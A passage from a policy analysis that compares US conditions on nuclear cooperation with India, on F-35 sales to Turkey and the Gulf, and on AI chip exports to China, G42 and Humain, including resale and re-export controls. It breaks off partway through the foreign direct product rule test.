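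### How India lost its suppliers

In 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. It had made the plutonium in CIRUS, a research reactor supplied by Canada that used heavy water from the United States. The United States responded by organising other exporters into the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 1975. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which added the strict conditions to Section 123.

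Two of that law's rules kept India from buying American nuclear exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. A buyer not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, and American exports had to stop if it exploded a nuclear device after March 1978. The NPT recognises only the five countries that tested before 1967, so American law treats India as a state without nuclear weapons, even though it tested several in 1998. The NSG adopted the same safeguards condition in 1992, which prevented most other suppliers from selling to India too.

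### From joint statement to agreement

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would restore nuclear trade. India promised to separate its civilian and military plants, open the civilian ones to inspection, continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests, and keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from countries that lacked it. Bush promised to seek changes to American law and to the NSG's rules.

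Congress passed the Hyde Act in December 2006. It let the President waive the requirement for safeguards on all Indian facilities, Congress's review of individual export licences, and the penalties for India's 1998 tests and continuing weapons work. It did not let him waive the penalty for a future test. Before using these powers, the President had to certify that seven conditions had been met, including a credible separation plan, a safeguards agreement approved by the IAEA's board, and a consensus decision by the NSG to make an exception for India.

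India's separation plan put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. Six already were, so the deal added eight. The remaining eight reactors stayed outside safeguards, along with India's enrichment plants, its breeder reactors and most of its reprocessing. India alone decides whether to declare future reactors civilian. It left some facilities off the civilian list only because they stood inside a larger strategic complex, and reactors on the military side could still supply the public grid. The Congressional Research Service questioned whether the plan really separated the civilian and military programmes.

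The IAEA's board approved India's safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008. India also agreed to an Additional Protocol, but its version requires information only about nuclear exports and omits most of the inspection powers in the standard text.

The NSG met in Vienna the following month. It decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked the exception. Several governments wanted the text to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to India and to end all nuclear supply if India tested again. The statement the group adopted on 6 September contains neither condition and says only that the exemption is "based on" India's commitments. New Zealand declared that an Indian test would void the exemption, but the members would need consensus to cut off supplies.

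Bush sent the agreement to Congress four days later. Congress waived its usual 30-day consultation period and approved the agreement in three weeks, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. Lawmakers had little reason to hold out, because the NSG had already allowed other countries to supply India. France signed its own nuclear agreement with India on 30 September, the day before the Senate voted. The American agreement entered into force in December 2008 and lasts 40 years, according to Kerr and Nikitin.

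### Who gained from the trade

India had told Washington that it intended to buy American reactors totaling at least 10,000 megawatts. But the Arms Control Association noted in September 2026 that no American company had sold it a reactor since 2008. Russia, which was already building two reactors in India, signed an agreement to build more, and French and Kazakh companies supplied uranium.

The main obstacle for American companies was a 2010 Indian law that could make a reactor's supplier, as well as its operator, pay for damage from an accident. American officials spent years asking India to align the law with an international convention on nuclear liability. French and Russian officials also had concerns about the law, but Russia already had reactors under construction.

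In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the liability law with the SHANTI Act, which also lets private companies build, own and operate nuclear plants for the first time. The state keeps control of enrichment, reprocessing and other sensitive work (Sahdev and Das, *India opened the reactor, not the fuel*, 2026). India wants to increase its nuclear capacity from about 8.8 gigawatts to 100 by 2047. The draft rules hold a plant's operator liable regardless of fault and require it to carry insurance (Open Magazine, *Who Pays If a Nuclear Accident Happens?*, 2026).

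World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026) reported that the government opened a public consultation on those rules in August. American nuclear companies were preparing detailed comments that month, according to The New Indian Express' *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026). The reform may finally produce the sales that supporters of the 2008 agreement expected. Even so, the Indian case shows that when negotiators relax a security condition in return for future business, the buyer's domestic law can block that business for years.

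### Pakistan and the NSG

China joined the NSG in 2004. The group's rules discourage reactor sales to Pakistan, which, like India, is outside the NPT and does not accept safeguards on its whole programme. However, the rules exempt agreements a member made before joining. China already had contracts from 1990 and 2000 for two reactors at Pakistan's Chashma site. It argued that units 3 and 4 there were also "grandfathered", according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Pakistan*.

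China has since gone much further. It supplied all six of Pakistan's operable reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Ceremony marks first concrete for Pakistan unit*, and is building a seventh at Chashma. The World Nuclear Association's *Pakistan* dates the deal for the seventh to 2023 and says China is financing 85 per cent of the construction cost. China signed that contract 19 years after joining the NSG, so it is difficult to describe as an old commitment. The IAEA's board unanimously approved safeguards for the new reactor in March 2026, according to Dawn's *IAEA okays Pakistan’s application of safeguards at Chashma nuclear power plant* (2026), but these safeguards will not open the rest of Pakistan's programme to inspectors.

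The Indian exception probably did not cause these sales, since China was supplying Pakistan long before 2008 and its legal argument did not rely on India. But the exception made it harder for the United States to object, because Washington had just persuaded the group to set aside the same rule for its own partner.

India did not get everything it wanted either. The United States has supported Indian membership of the NSG since 2010, and the group discussed it in 2011 and 2012 without reaching a decision. India applied formally in 2016, but China opposed admitting a country outside the NPT. The group decides by consensus, so China could block this larger exception even though the United States had obtained an earlier one under the same rule. The group had 48 members in 2016, not including India, and the Arms Control Association still counted 48 in September 2026.

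### Was the exception worth it?

The Bush administration argued that decades of isolation had not disarmed India and that the country could be more useful as an ally against the spread of nuclear weapons. India's votes with the United States on Iran's nuclear programme at the IAEA in 2005 and 2006 gave this argument some support. But after the first vote, Indian officials said they opposed declaring Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Before the second, the American ambassador publicly warned that Congress would reject the nuclear deal if India did not support the United States, so India may have voted that way to protect the deal, without having changed its view.

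Critics thought Washington had asked for too little. India had already stopped testing and had a fairly good record of controlling its nuclear exports, so several of its promises repeated existing policy. It refused to stop making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. Imported fuel could also help the weapons programme, because India could run its civilian reactors on foreign uranium and save its own for bombs. Safeguards that cover only the imported uranium cannot prevent this.

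The United States and India became closer partners after 2008, though their shared concern about China would probably have brought them together anyway. The extra safeguards were a small gain. But countries that had given up nuclear weapons in return for civilian trade saw India get the trade and keep its weapons. The exception has not spread as far as critics feared, since the NSG has not formally exempted any other country outside the NPT. On balance, the exception seems to have helped American diplomacy more than nonproliferation, and Washington could probably have obtained firmer terms.

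The weakest part of the India deal was the NSG waiver, which has no expiry date or automatic penalty and can be revoked only if all NSG members agree. BIS did better with G42's chip exemption, which lapses in April 2027 unless BIS extends it.

### Would a refused buyer go elsewhere?

A reactor buyer can often turn to suppliers outside the United States. According to the Arms Control Association, Saudi Arabia has asked four foreign companies, none of them American, to bid for its first two large reactors: Russia's Rosatom, China National Nuclear Corporation, France's EDF and South Korea's KEPCO. KEPCO may be less independent of the United States than it looks, because its reactors in the UAE derive from American technology. But Russia and China can offer complete reactors and fuel without US approval.

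After the Indian exception, American officials pressed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to tighten its rules on enrichment and other sensitive exports, partly because Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had promised this to a leading member of the House. Until then, the group had mainly asked suppliers to "exercise restraint". In 2011 it agreed on specific criteria, which the Carnegie Endowment called a "patchwork compromise" between governments worried about proliferation and those that feared discrimination by the few countries that already make nuclear fuel.

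The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) reproduces the guidelines. Under them, suppliers should not export enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the recipient belongs to the NPT and complies with it, has no serious unresolved safeguards breach, and has effective export controls. The recipient must also sign an agreement with the supplier's government on peaceful use, permanent safeguards and resale, and accept security and safety standards. For enrichment plants, suppliers should seek a legally binding commitment not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent uranium-235, and should keep the recipient from learning how to copy the equipment. The NPT requirement excludes India, so The Hindu treated the 2011 decision as a retreat from the broad waiver of 2008.

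The recipient should also have an Additional Protocol in force. "Pending this", it may use other suitable safeguards that the IAEA's board has approved, such as a regional inspection system. The clause suits Argentina and Brazil, which have a joint accounting system but no Additional Protocol. American officials might try to apply it to the Saudi safeguards agreement, but "pending" implies that a protocol is on its way, and Saudi Arabia has refused one. According to the State Department's own assessment, the kingdom also lacks comprehensive export controls.

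These guidelines are not binding, so Russia or China could still sell Saudi Arabia an enrichment plant. Neither has done so, although both already cooperate with the kingdom on nuclear energy. They also have a commercial reason to refuse. Rosatom prefers to sell a reactor together with fuel for its whole lifetime, and a customer that enriches its own uranium needs less Russian fuel. The argument that Saudi Arabia would buy enrichment elsewhere is therefore weak. It could become stronger if the United States ignores the Additional Protocol requirement, because other suppliers could then cite that precedent.

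Armed drones are a better example for those who favour selling. For years the United States declined to sell armed Predators and Reapers to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, largely because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporters that discourages sales of large drones. All three bought cheaper, less capable armed drones from China instead, and Jordan put some of its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019. But the Chinese drones could carry out strikes, so the American refusal did not keep armed drones out of the region. In 2020 the first Trump administration relaxed its interpretation of the arrangement, partly to help American manufacturers compete.

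### Selling H200s to China

The same argument influenced the debate about selling chips to China. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argues that the harder it is for China to buy American chips, the more it will invest in its own. In January 2026 BIS made it possible to sell China Nvidia's H200, a chip about one generation behind the best then available, and AMD's comparable MI325X.

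BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance, which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800 (1,980 × 8). The January rule covers chips that score below 21,000 and move less than 6,500 gigabytes of data a second to and from memory. A GB300-class chip, assumed earlier to perform 5,000 trillion operations a second, would score 40,000, well above the rule's limit.

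Under the rule, BIS reviews each licence application instead of presuming it will refuse, according to the law firm Covington (2026), but it can still refuse. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay American orders and that no military user will have access to the chips, including over a network. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before export. Most of them come from Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing and incur a 25 per cent tariff on entry. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) suggests that this route may get around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

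The rule also limits sales of each chip to China to half the total processing performance that American customers have received. CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, about 85 per cent of them to American customers. China's limit would then be 850,000 chips, half of the 1.7 million sold to Americans. Including AMD's chip raises the limit to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. That equals the processing capacity of roughly 350,000 GB300s, ten times what Washington approved for each of G42 and Humain in November 2025.

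In January, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. The newsletter article *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) described Beijing as still blocking American chips in May.

This response weakens the argument that selling chips would keep Chinese customers. American restrictions probably did encourage investment in Chinese chips, as Brookings argues, but China's government continued to favour domestic suppliers even when the United States offered to sell. Just Security reports that Chinese developers were already reducing their dependence on American chips. DeepSeek, for example, still trained models on them but was adapting its software to run on Chinese hardware.

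Large sales to China could also strengthen Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer and the rival that negotiators worry about in other countries. If Chinese AI companies received 890,000 H200s, Huawei would have more of its own chips to export. Similarly, imported uranium could free India's domestic uranium for weapons.

### How much could Huawei export?

RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (2025), an opinion article, cites industry forecasts that Huawei would ship more than 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025. It also cites Huawei's plans for four new generations by 2028 and a domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The number of chips is a poor measure of a rival's capacity, however, and ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* recommends multiplying it by the quality of each chip to get total computing power.

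CNAS does this for 2026 using two forecasts. SemiAnalysis, a research company, expected 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, while Bloomberg expected 600,000 plus 100,000 of a newer model. CNAS converts both forecasts into H200 equivalents and averages them to get 390,000. Its figures imply that a 910C has about three-quarters of an H200's processing capacity, and that the two forecasts come to roughly 230,000 and 550,000 H200 equivalents. The range is wide because nobody knows how quickly China can overcome its shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

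Huawei's past deliveries may also overstate what Chinese factories can make. CNAS reports that Huawei probably used the company Sophgo as a front to obtain nearly 3 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for an earlier Ascend processor.

The table compares China's estimated output with the Gulf's plans. It assumes that every chip in those plans is a GB300 and that each has the processing capacity of 2.5 H200s.

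| Planned purchase | GB300s | H200 equivalents | Years of China's estimated 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 or Humain, approval of November 2025 | 35,000 | 88,000 | 0.2 |
| Qatar, through 2028 | 300,000 | 750,000 | 1.9 |
| UAE, annual limit in the preliminary understanding | 500,000 | 1,250,000 | 3.2 |
| Humain's full plans | 600,000 | 1,500,000 | 3.8 |

To replace one of the November 2025 approvals, China would therefore have had to divert about a fifth of its output for the year. The UAE's annual limit would exceed even the higher of the two forecasts by more than half. Chinese companies also want these chips themselves. FDD (2025), which supports strict export controls, describes a lack of compute as the main constraint on China's AI developers. Beijing might still send chips abroad to win influence, but each shipment would leave fewer for Chinese companies.

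### Checking a rival's offer

A negotiator who hears that a buyer will otherwise turn to Huawei should first find out how many chips the buyer wants. The threat is credible for a few thousand chips, since exporting that many would hardly affect China's domestic supply and might be worthwhile for political reasons. It is much less credible for hundreds of thousands. The negotiator should also find out whether the rival needs parts or permission from the United States or its allies, and whether the rival's government wants to sell.

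Delivery dates matter more for chips than for reactors. The UAE's Korean reactors took 15 years from selection to full operation, so a reactor buyer could wait a year or two for a better offer without much harm. A chip buyer that waits until 2028 for a promised Huawei model loses two years of use, while American chips keep improving. The waiting time could shrink quickly if China solves its memory problem, so negotiators in 2027 should not rely on an estimate from January 2026.

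How well a chip performs depends on what the buyer wants to do with it. According to FDD, Huawei's chips have slower memory, weaker connections between chips and less mature software, which lengthen training and limit the size of models. These weaknesses matter greatly to a buyer that wants to train a frontier model, but less to one that mainly wants to run open-weight models for its own ministries and companies. The negotiator should therefore compare the two systems on the buyer's own tasks rather than on peak speed, and include the cost of electricity and of adapting software.

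A buyer that claims to have a rival supplier can support much of that claim by showing a written offer with a model number, quantity, price and delivery schedule. If the offer is real but covers only a tenth of the chips the buyer wants, the United States does not need to drop its conditions on the other nine-tenths.

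## Excluding Chinese and Russian technology

A buyer may want to use equipment from more than one supplier. The United States sometimes objects, even if the buyer keeps every promise about the American goods, because Chinese or Russian equipment nearby could collect information about them. It therefore asks the buyer to keep such equipment away or get rid of it. Turkey refused and lost access to the American F-35 stealth fighter. The UAE's talks about buying the F-35 broke down partly over Chinese telecoms equipment, but two years later its AI company G42 began giving up Chinese hardware to get American chips.

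### What a radar or phone network could learn

The F-35 is hard to detect because its shape and coatings send very little of a radar's signal back to the radar. Engineers call the strength of this reflection the radar cross-section, σ. The greatest distance R at which a given radar can detect an aircraft grows with the fourth root of σ:

R ∝ σ^(1/4)

Cutting the cross-section 10,000-fold therefore cuts the detection distance to a tenth. But the reflection varies with the viewing angle and the radar's frequency. If an air-defence crew found an angle from which the aircraft reflects 16 times as strongly, it could detect the aircraft from twice as far away. A radar near an F-35 base could measure these variations for years.

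Russia's S-400 combines radars of this kind with long-range anti-aircraft missiles. In 2019 the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Ellen Lord, called it an intelligence-collection platform that Turkey could not keep near places where F-35s are based and repaired, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD*. The measurements would still have to reach Russia, for example through technicians who service the system or hidden functions in its software.

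A mobile phone network can work as a radar. Its masts transmit constantly, and an aircraft reflects some of the signal. A receiver that picks up both the direct signal and the reflection can measure the delay between them, which gives the length of the path from mast to aircraft to receiver. Measurements from several masts then narrow down the aircraft's position. The pilot gets no warning because no separate radar has to transmit.

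American officials have repeatedly warned that a dense 5G network controlled by Huawei could passively track F-35s and their operators without the host country's knowledge, according to The Washington Institute's *Unpacking the UAE F-35 Negotiations*. Britain banned Huawei from its 5G networks, largely under American pressure. South Korea is also in the F-35 programme but depends too heavily on China to exclude Chinese technology from its telecoms. Washington has tolerated this, so the exclusion of Chinese technology is negotiable for some allies.

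### Turkey and the S-400

Turkey was an original partner in the F-35 programme. It planned to buy 100 aircraft, and Turkish companies made more than 900 parts. It also wanted an air-defence system, and the United States had been trying to sell it the Patriot since at least 2013. According to The Moscow Times (2019), President Erdogan insisted that the sale include the technology for Turkey to build its own missiles, and the Obama administration refused. In 2017 Turkey signed a contract for the Russian S-400, worth about $2.5 billion (Manuel, 2026, *US Reaffirms Conditions for Turkey's F-35 Jet Transfer*).

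In June 2019 the Pentagon said it would stop training Turkish personnel on the F-35 by 31 July unless Turkey dropped the S-400. Lord said that none of these steps was irreversible and that Turkey could still change course (U.S. Department of Defense, 2019). Deliveries of the S-400 began the next month, and on 17 July the United States removed Turkey from the programme. The White House said that the F-35 "cannot coexist with a Russian intelligence collection platform" and that it had made several offers to move Turkey to the front of the queue for Patriots.

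Turkey called the alleged danger to the F-35 "baseless". It had proposed a working group with NATO to examine the question but received no answer, according to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Release Regarding the U.S.’s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019).

Congress wrote the exclusion into law that December. A year later the first Trump administration sanctioned Turkey's defence procurement agency under the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA), which penalises large purchases from Russia's arms industry. The sanctions banned all American export licences for the agency and froze the assets of its president and other officers, as Pompeo (2020) announced in *The United States Sanctions Turkey*. Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration Sanctions Turkey’s Military Procurement Agency* notes that the United States had sanctioned a Chinese military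 agency in 2018 for buying the same system, but took much longer to act against a NATO ally.

The dispute has been expensive, mostly for Turkey. The Pentagon estimated that Turkish companies would lose more than $9 billion of work over the life of the programme. Turkey had paid $1.4 billion for F-35s, and six of its aircraft are still in storage in the United States. Turkey's foreign minister reportedly said in 2025 that the sanctions had obstructed the purchase of about $20 billion of spare parts for its older F-16s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026).

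Moving production out of Turkey cost the United States $500 million to $600 million in one-time engineering work. Ten months after the removal, Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the programme had identified new sources for 1,005 Turkish-made parts, but suppliers were making 15 key parts too slowly. The American cost was at most a fifteenth of the $9 billion that Turkey lost, although Turkey's figure is expected revenue, not profit.

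### The 2026 negotiations

President Trump wants to sell Turkey the F-35, but the 2019 law still bars the sale. Before the administration can waive the ban, it must certify that Turkey no longer has the S-400 or any associated equipment or personnel. Turkey must also give credible assurances that it won't accept the system again, and must not have bought other Russian equipment since July 2019 that would increase the risk to the F-35. The waiver can't take effect until 90 days after the certification.

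According to Semafor's *‘At a standstill’* (2026), the State Department reportedly told members of Congress in July that Turkey had "not yet met" these conditions, and the sale was still stalled in August. On 1 December Trump said that Turkey had "agreed to get rid of" the S-400s (Holland and Pamuk, *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses*, 2026). Two days later, Turkish defence officials did not confirm this but said that contacts on the F-35 and the sanctions would continue (Hürriyet Daily News, *Defense officials*). Even if the administration certified Turkey's compliance in mid-December, it could not transfer any aircraft before mid-March 2027.

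The main practical question is where to put the S-400s. One option is to dismantle them and store them in the American-controlled part of Incirlik Air Base in southern Turkey, but it is unclear whether Turkey would then "no longer possess" them. Selling them to a third country could require Russia's approval, and the Kremlin confirmed in July that it had discussed the issue with Turkey, according to Al-Monitor's *In first, Russia confirms S-400 talks with Turkey amid transfer reports* (2026).

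Press reports have named the UAE as a possible buyer of the S-400s, and *F-35 and KAAN* (Mandalidis, 2026) mentions Saudi Arabia. A sale to either country could recreate the problem there. The Congressional Research Service warns that S-400s in the UAE might raise questions about the security of American military technology there, and Saudi Arabia hopes to receive F-35s.

### F-35s for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

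The first Trump administration agreed to sell the UAE the F-35 in 2020, after the country established relations with Israel. An attempt in the Senate to block the sale failed. The contracts followed in January 2021 and covered up to 50 aircraft for $10.4 billion, as part of a $23 billion package that also included drones and munitions, according to the *United Arab Emirates Embassy in Washington, DC Statement on Letters of Agreement* (2021).

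But the UAE had agreed in 2019 that Huawei would supply its 5G network, including hundreds of masts. American officials were also worried about Chinese activity at Emirati ports, including a suspected secret military installation near Abu Dhabi. The Biden administration said it would go ahead with the sale but wanted a clear understanding of the UAE's obligations "before, during and after delivery", according to The Algemeiner's *US Intends to Move Forward on F-35 Sale to UAE* (2021). The head of the US-UAE Business Council said in The Express Tribune that the administration also pressed for commitments on how and where the UAE would operate the aircraft.

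The UAE suspended the talks in December 2021. An Emirati official blamed "sovereign operational restrictions", among other reasons, according to *UAE suspends discussions with US on F-35 sale over sovereignty concerns* (Karam, 2021). Huawei was therefore only part of the dispute. Barbara Leaf, the State Department's senior Middle East official, told Congress in 2022 that 5G was "just one of several" issues, according to Middle East Eye.

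Days before the suspension, the UAE had announced it would buy 80 Rafale fighters from France. It had used a similar tactic in the 1990s, when it bought French Mirages and then persuaded the United States to develop an F-16 more advanced than the US Air Force's own. This time the United States did not give way. In 2024 a senior Emirati official said the country did not plan to reopen the talks, whoever won the American election, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UAE does not plan to re-open F-35 fighter jet talks with US*.

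Saudi Arabia seems to have been offered the F-35 on easier terms. President Trump approved future deliveries in November 2025, during the crown prince's visit to Washington, and the White House announcement did not set out any conditions on Chinese equipment. Press reports that month described a Pentagon intelligence assessment that China could obtain the aircraft's technology through its ties with Saudi Arabia. American officials expected the Saudi version to be less capable than Israel's, because US law protects Israel's military advantage over its neighbours. That limit would not keep Chinese equipment away from the aircraft.

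### Chinese hardware, shares and staff in AI companies

The fear in a data centre is that Chinese network equipment could copy model weights passing through it, or that an employee could copy them. A company with Chinese investors or partners might also let those investors or partners use its chips. These risks differ from those in arms sales, where the concern can be exposing an aircraft's radar signature.

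The United States extended its chip controls to the Gulf in October 2023. That December, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. Its agreement with Microsoft required neither step, but Chavez notes that G42 took them partly in anticipation of that agreement and partly in response to it. G42 also needed American licences, which gave it a strong reason to please the officials who would grant them.

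Humain made a similar promise. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company would not buy Huawei equipment, according to press reports in 2025. This was an easier promise for Humain to make because it was only months old and had little to remove.

Chavez expected both countries' export licences to ban Chinese-origin technology. Taken literally, that ban would cover batteries, cables and cooling fans, and would make a data centre more expensive without making it much safer. A sensible licence would apply the ban only to listed equipment that carries data or controls other machines.

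The expected ban on Chinese staff is easier to write, but it would exclude many honest engineers and would not stop leaks by employees of other nationalities. Restrictions on foreign staff could also hurt the UAE, because only about 15 per cent of its AI talent was educated there, according to an estimate cited in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

Emirati officials have also reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42 once it becomes a U.S. company. This would give Washington more oversight than G42's sale of its Chinese shares did, although the company's data centres would still be in Abu Dhabi.

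These exclusions are less durable than the ban on F-35s for Turkey, which is a statute and has lasted seven years despite a president who wants to make the sale. When BIS exempted G42 from most licence requirements in July 2026, new shipments no longer came with the licence conditions imposed on earlier ones. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia in return. The November rule restored some control over data centres with Chinese customers, but it does not address Chinese equipment or staff inside them.

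### What each side could verify

| Condition | What the United States could check | What the buyer could check |
|---|---|---|
| No S-400s in Turkey | Whether the launchers and radars have left; less easily, whether spare parts or Russian-trained staff remain | Whether the aircraft arrive, but not how much the S-400 endangers them |
| No Huawei network near Emirati F-35 bases | Where the masts are and who made them, but not everything the software does | Whether the aircraft arrive, but not how well a network could track them |
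| No Chinese hardware at G42 | The equipment in any building that inspectors may enter, but not in other buildings | Whether Washington approves chip exports |
| No Chinese shares at G42 | Whether G42 still owns them; less easily, whether a related fund bought them | Whether Washington approves chip exports |

Turkey and the UAE were in a difficult position because the evidence for the danger was secret. To prove that the S-400 threatened the F-35, American officials would have had to explain what the S-400's radars might detect, which would reveal weaknesses in the aircraft. A NATO working group might have reduced Turkey's suspicion, but it would have faced the same problem.

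G42 could tell fairly quickly whether its concessions were working, because the United States approved chips for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE in September 2024, nine months after Xiao's announcement. But Just Security suggests that G42's reported ties to Huawei may have contributed to the State Department's continuing concerns, even after the company said it had removed the hardware.

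### Why G42 agreed and Turkey refused

The Pentagon announced its deadline late, in June 2019, two years after Turkey had signed its contract with Russia and only weeks before delivery. Cancelling would have cost Turkey money, angered Russia and made Erdogan appear to give in to an ultimatum. But Washington had warned Turkey many times before then, and G42 also had to undo earlier decisions, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

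G42 accepted US demands and Turkey did not because Turkey had alternatives to what the United States withheld. Turkey could still defend itself with its F-16s and develop its own fighter, whereas G42 could not build a leading AI business without advanced chips. The size of the loss does not explain the different outcomes, since Turkey gave up 100 of the world's most advanced fighters and billions of dollars of work, which was probably more than G42 stood to lose at the time.

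The UAE offers a better comparison, because it refused the conditions on the F-35 but later agreed to exclude Chinese technology in exchange for chips. It could buy Rafales instead of F-35s, but no other supplier could offer chips as good as Nvidia's in similar numbers. The chip condition was also easier to meet. G42 had to replace hardware in its own data centres, and American companies were eager to sell it better equipment. For the F-35, the UAE might have had to rebuild a national phone network and accept limits on how its air force operated. The exclusion agreed for chips applied to G42, and the UAE as a whole did not abandon Huawei.

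Turkey's apparent change of mind also suggests that how much a country loses by giving something up matters more than the reward. In March 2026 American ships, as part of NATO's air defences, intercepted four Iranian missiles reportedly heading for Turkey, and allies sent Patriot batteries to the country. Turkey is also reportedly considering an American or European replacement for the S-400. The Russian system is therefore probably worth less to Turkey now than in 2019, while the F-35 is still attractive.

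An exclusion clause is easiest to obtain before the buyer has installed the rival's equipment, and when the United States can offer a good replacement. This favours acting early with Humain, which has not yet built most of its planned data centres. Humain gave up almost nothing by making such a promise in 2025, but the promise would be much harder to obtain from a company that had already built its network around Huawei, because removing the equipment could mean shutting down working data centres.

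## Controlling resale and re-export

Keeping Huawei equipment out of a data centre stops protecting the chips there once the owner sells them. Buyers need US consent to transfer nuclear supplies or weapons to anyone else, and often need it to transfer chips. The nuclear and arms rules depend on a promise from the buyer's government, whereas the chip rules apply to whoever holds the chips. Only the nuclear rules routinely cover what a buyer makes with the goods.

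### Nuclear fuel and the plutonium in it

A Section 123 agreement bars the buyer from retransferring American nuclear supplies without American consent. According to the U.S. Code, the ban also applies to plutonium or enriched uranium that the buyer produces with those supplies. The United States may approve a transfer only if the next country accepts the same conditions.

The buyer needs approval before enriching or reprocessing material, even if the material never leaves the country. It also needs approval before otherwise changing the "form or content" of plutonium, highly enriched uranium or anything that has been inside a reactor.

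These approval rules cover any material used in a supplied reactor, wherever it came from. If a utility loads Kazakh uranium into an American-supplied reactor, the United States can veto the reprocessing of the used fuel. A large reactor needs 20,000 kilograms of fuel each year, and roughly 1 per cent of the used fuel, or about 200 kilograms, is plutonium. That plutonium forms inside the reactor, so a rule limited to the original shipment would not cover it.

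The United States gives its consent through a "subsequent arrangement". Kerr and Nikitin explain that the Energy Secretary must first determine that the arrangement will not harm the common defence and security, publish that finding, and wait at least 15 days. If the State, Energy or Defense Department or the NRC thinks the arrangement might contribute significantly to proliferation, the State Department must write an assessment first.

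Reprocessing requests also go to the two foreign affairs committees in Congress. If the plant did not reprocess fuel before March 1978, the Secretaries of State and Energy must judge that the arrangement will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give the most weight to whether the United States would learn of any diversion well before the country could turn the material into a bomb.

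### Consent for each shipment or for thirty years

The first test of this procedure came in August 1978, when Japan asked to send used fuel to Britain for reprocessing. The United States and Japan made similar arrangements for the next ten years. When they revised their Section 123 agreement in 1988, the United States gave 30 years' advance consent for Japan to send used fuel to Europe for reprocessing and to bring the separated plutonium back by sea. The agreement's initial term ended in July 2018, but it remains in force until one of the governments terminates it.

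India's 2008 agreement gives a different kind of advance consent. India may reprocess American-supplied material, but only after it builds a new national reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards. An arrangement signed in July 2010 sets the procedures for two such plants and lets American officials inspect their physical protection. If India wants to reprocess fuel from American-supplied reactors in any additional plant, the administration must submit a new arrangement to Congress.

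Japan's arrangement let its utilities plan decades ahead, which matters for an industry whose plants take years to build. But American officials in 1988 had to guess how much plutonium Japan would need in 2018 and how stable its region would be by then. India's arrangement leaves the United States more control because the consent depends on where the work takes place and who inspects it.

The Indian approach seems more useful for chips. A 30-year consent would outlast several generations of hardware, but BIS could let a buyer move chips freely among named data centres that BIS can inspect. G42's temporary exemption from most licence requirements already works somewhat like advance consent, but it depends mainly on who receives the chips, not on safeguards at a particular building.

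### A government's promise about its weapons

Section 3 of the AECA, in the U.S. Code (2020), lets the United States sell a weapon only to a government that has made two promises. The government must not give the weapon to anyone except its own officers, employees or agents, and it must not use the weapon, or let others use it, for any purpose other than the one it was supplied for. The President can consent to exceptions. The first promise also covers transfers within the country, so a defence ministry needs consent before it gives a vehicle to a private militia that is not its agent.

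The law also bars the President from approving a transfer unless the United States would itself supply the weapon to the receiving country. For significant items, either the current owner must first make the weapon unusable for military purposes, or the next owner must promise in writing not to pass it on without American consent. The consent requirement can therefore continue through a series of owners.

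Under the Code's 2020 edition, the President must notify Congress before approving a transfer of major defence equipment that originally cost at least $14 million, or of other defence articles that originally cost at least $50 million. Congress then usually has 30 days to pass a joint resolution prohibiting the transfer. For transfers to NATO members and five other close partners, Congress has 15 days and the thresholds are higher. Using the original price matters because old weapons may still be dangerous after losing most of their market value.

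As an exception, a country can transfer American parts inside foreign weapons to the government of a NATO member or one of the five partners without prior consent. The parts must not be among the more sensitive kinds, and the country must inform Washington within 30 days.

### Chip rules that follow the hardware

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to the chip itself, so they don't depend on a promise from the buyer's government. They cover re-export to another country and a change of user or use within the same country. Whether the holder needs a licence depends on the type of chip, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

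The rules can also bind someone who had no part in the original sale, and BIS can change the holder's duties after delivery. A reactor buyer's government knows its obligations when it signs the agreement, but a chip owner may need a licence in December for a transfer it could make freely in October.

Most advanced chips come from factories outside the United States. The foreign direct product rule brings many of them under American law, and the test in BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) has several steps. For an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan, they are:

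1. Did someone make the chip directly from specified American technology or software? If not, did it come from a factory that is itself a product of such technology, or that uses an essential piece of equipment that is? Testing equipment counts, so a single American-designed machine can be enough.
2. Is the chip, or the computer containing it, on BIS's list of advanced computing items?
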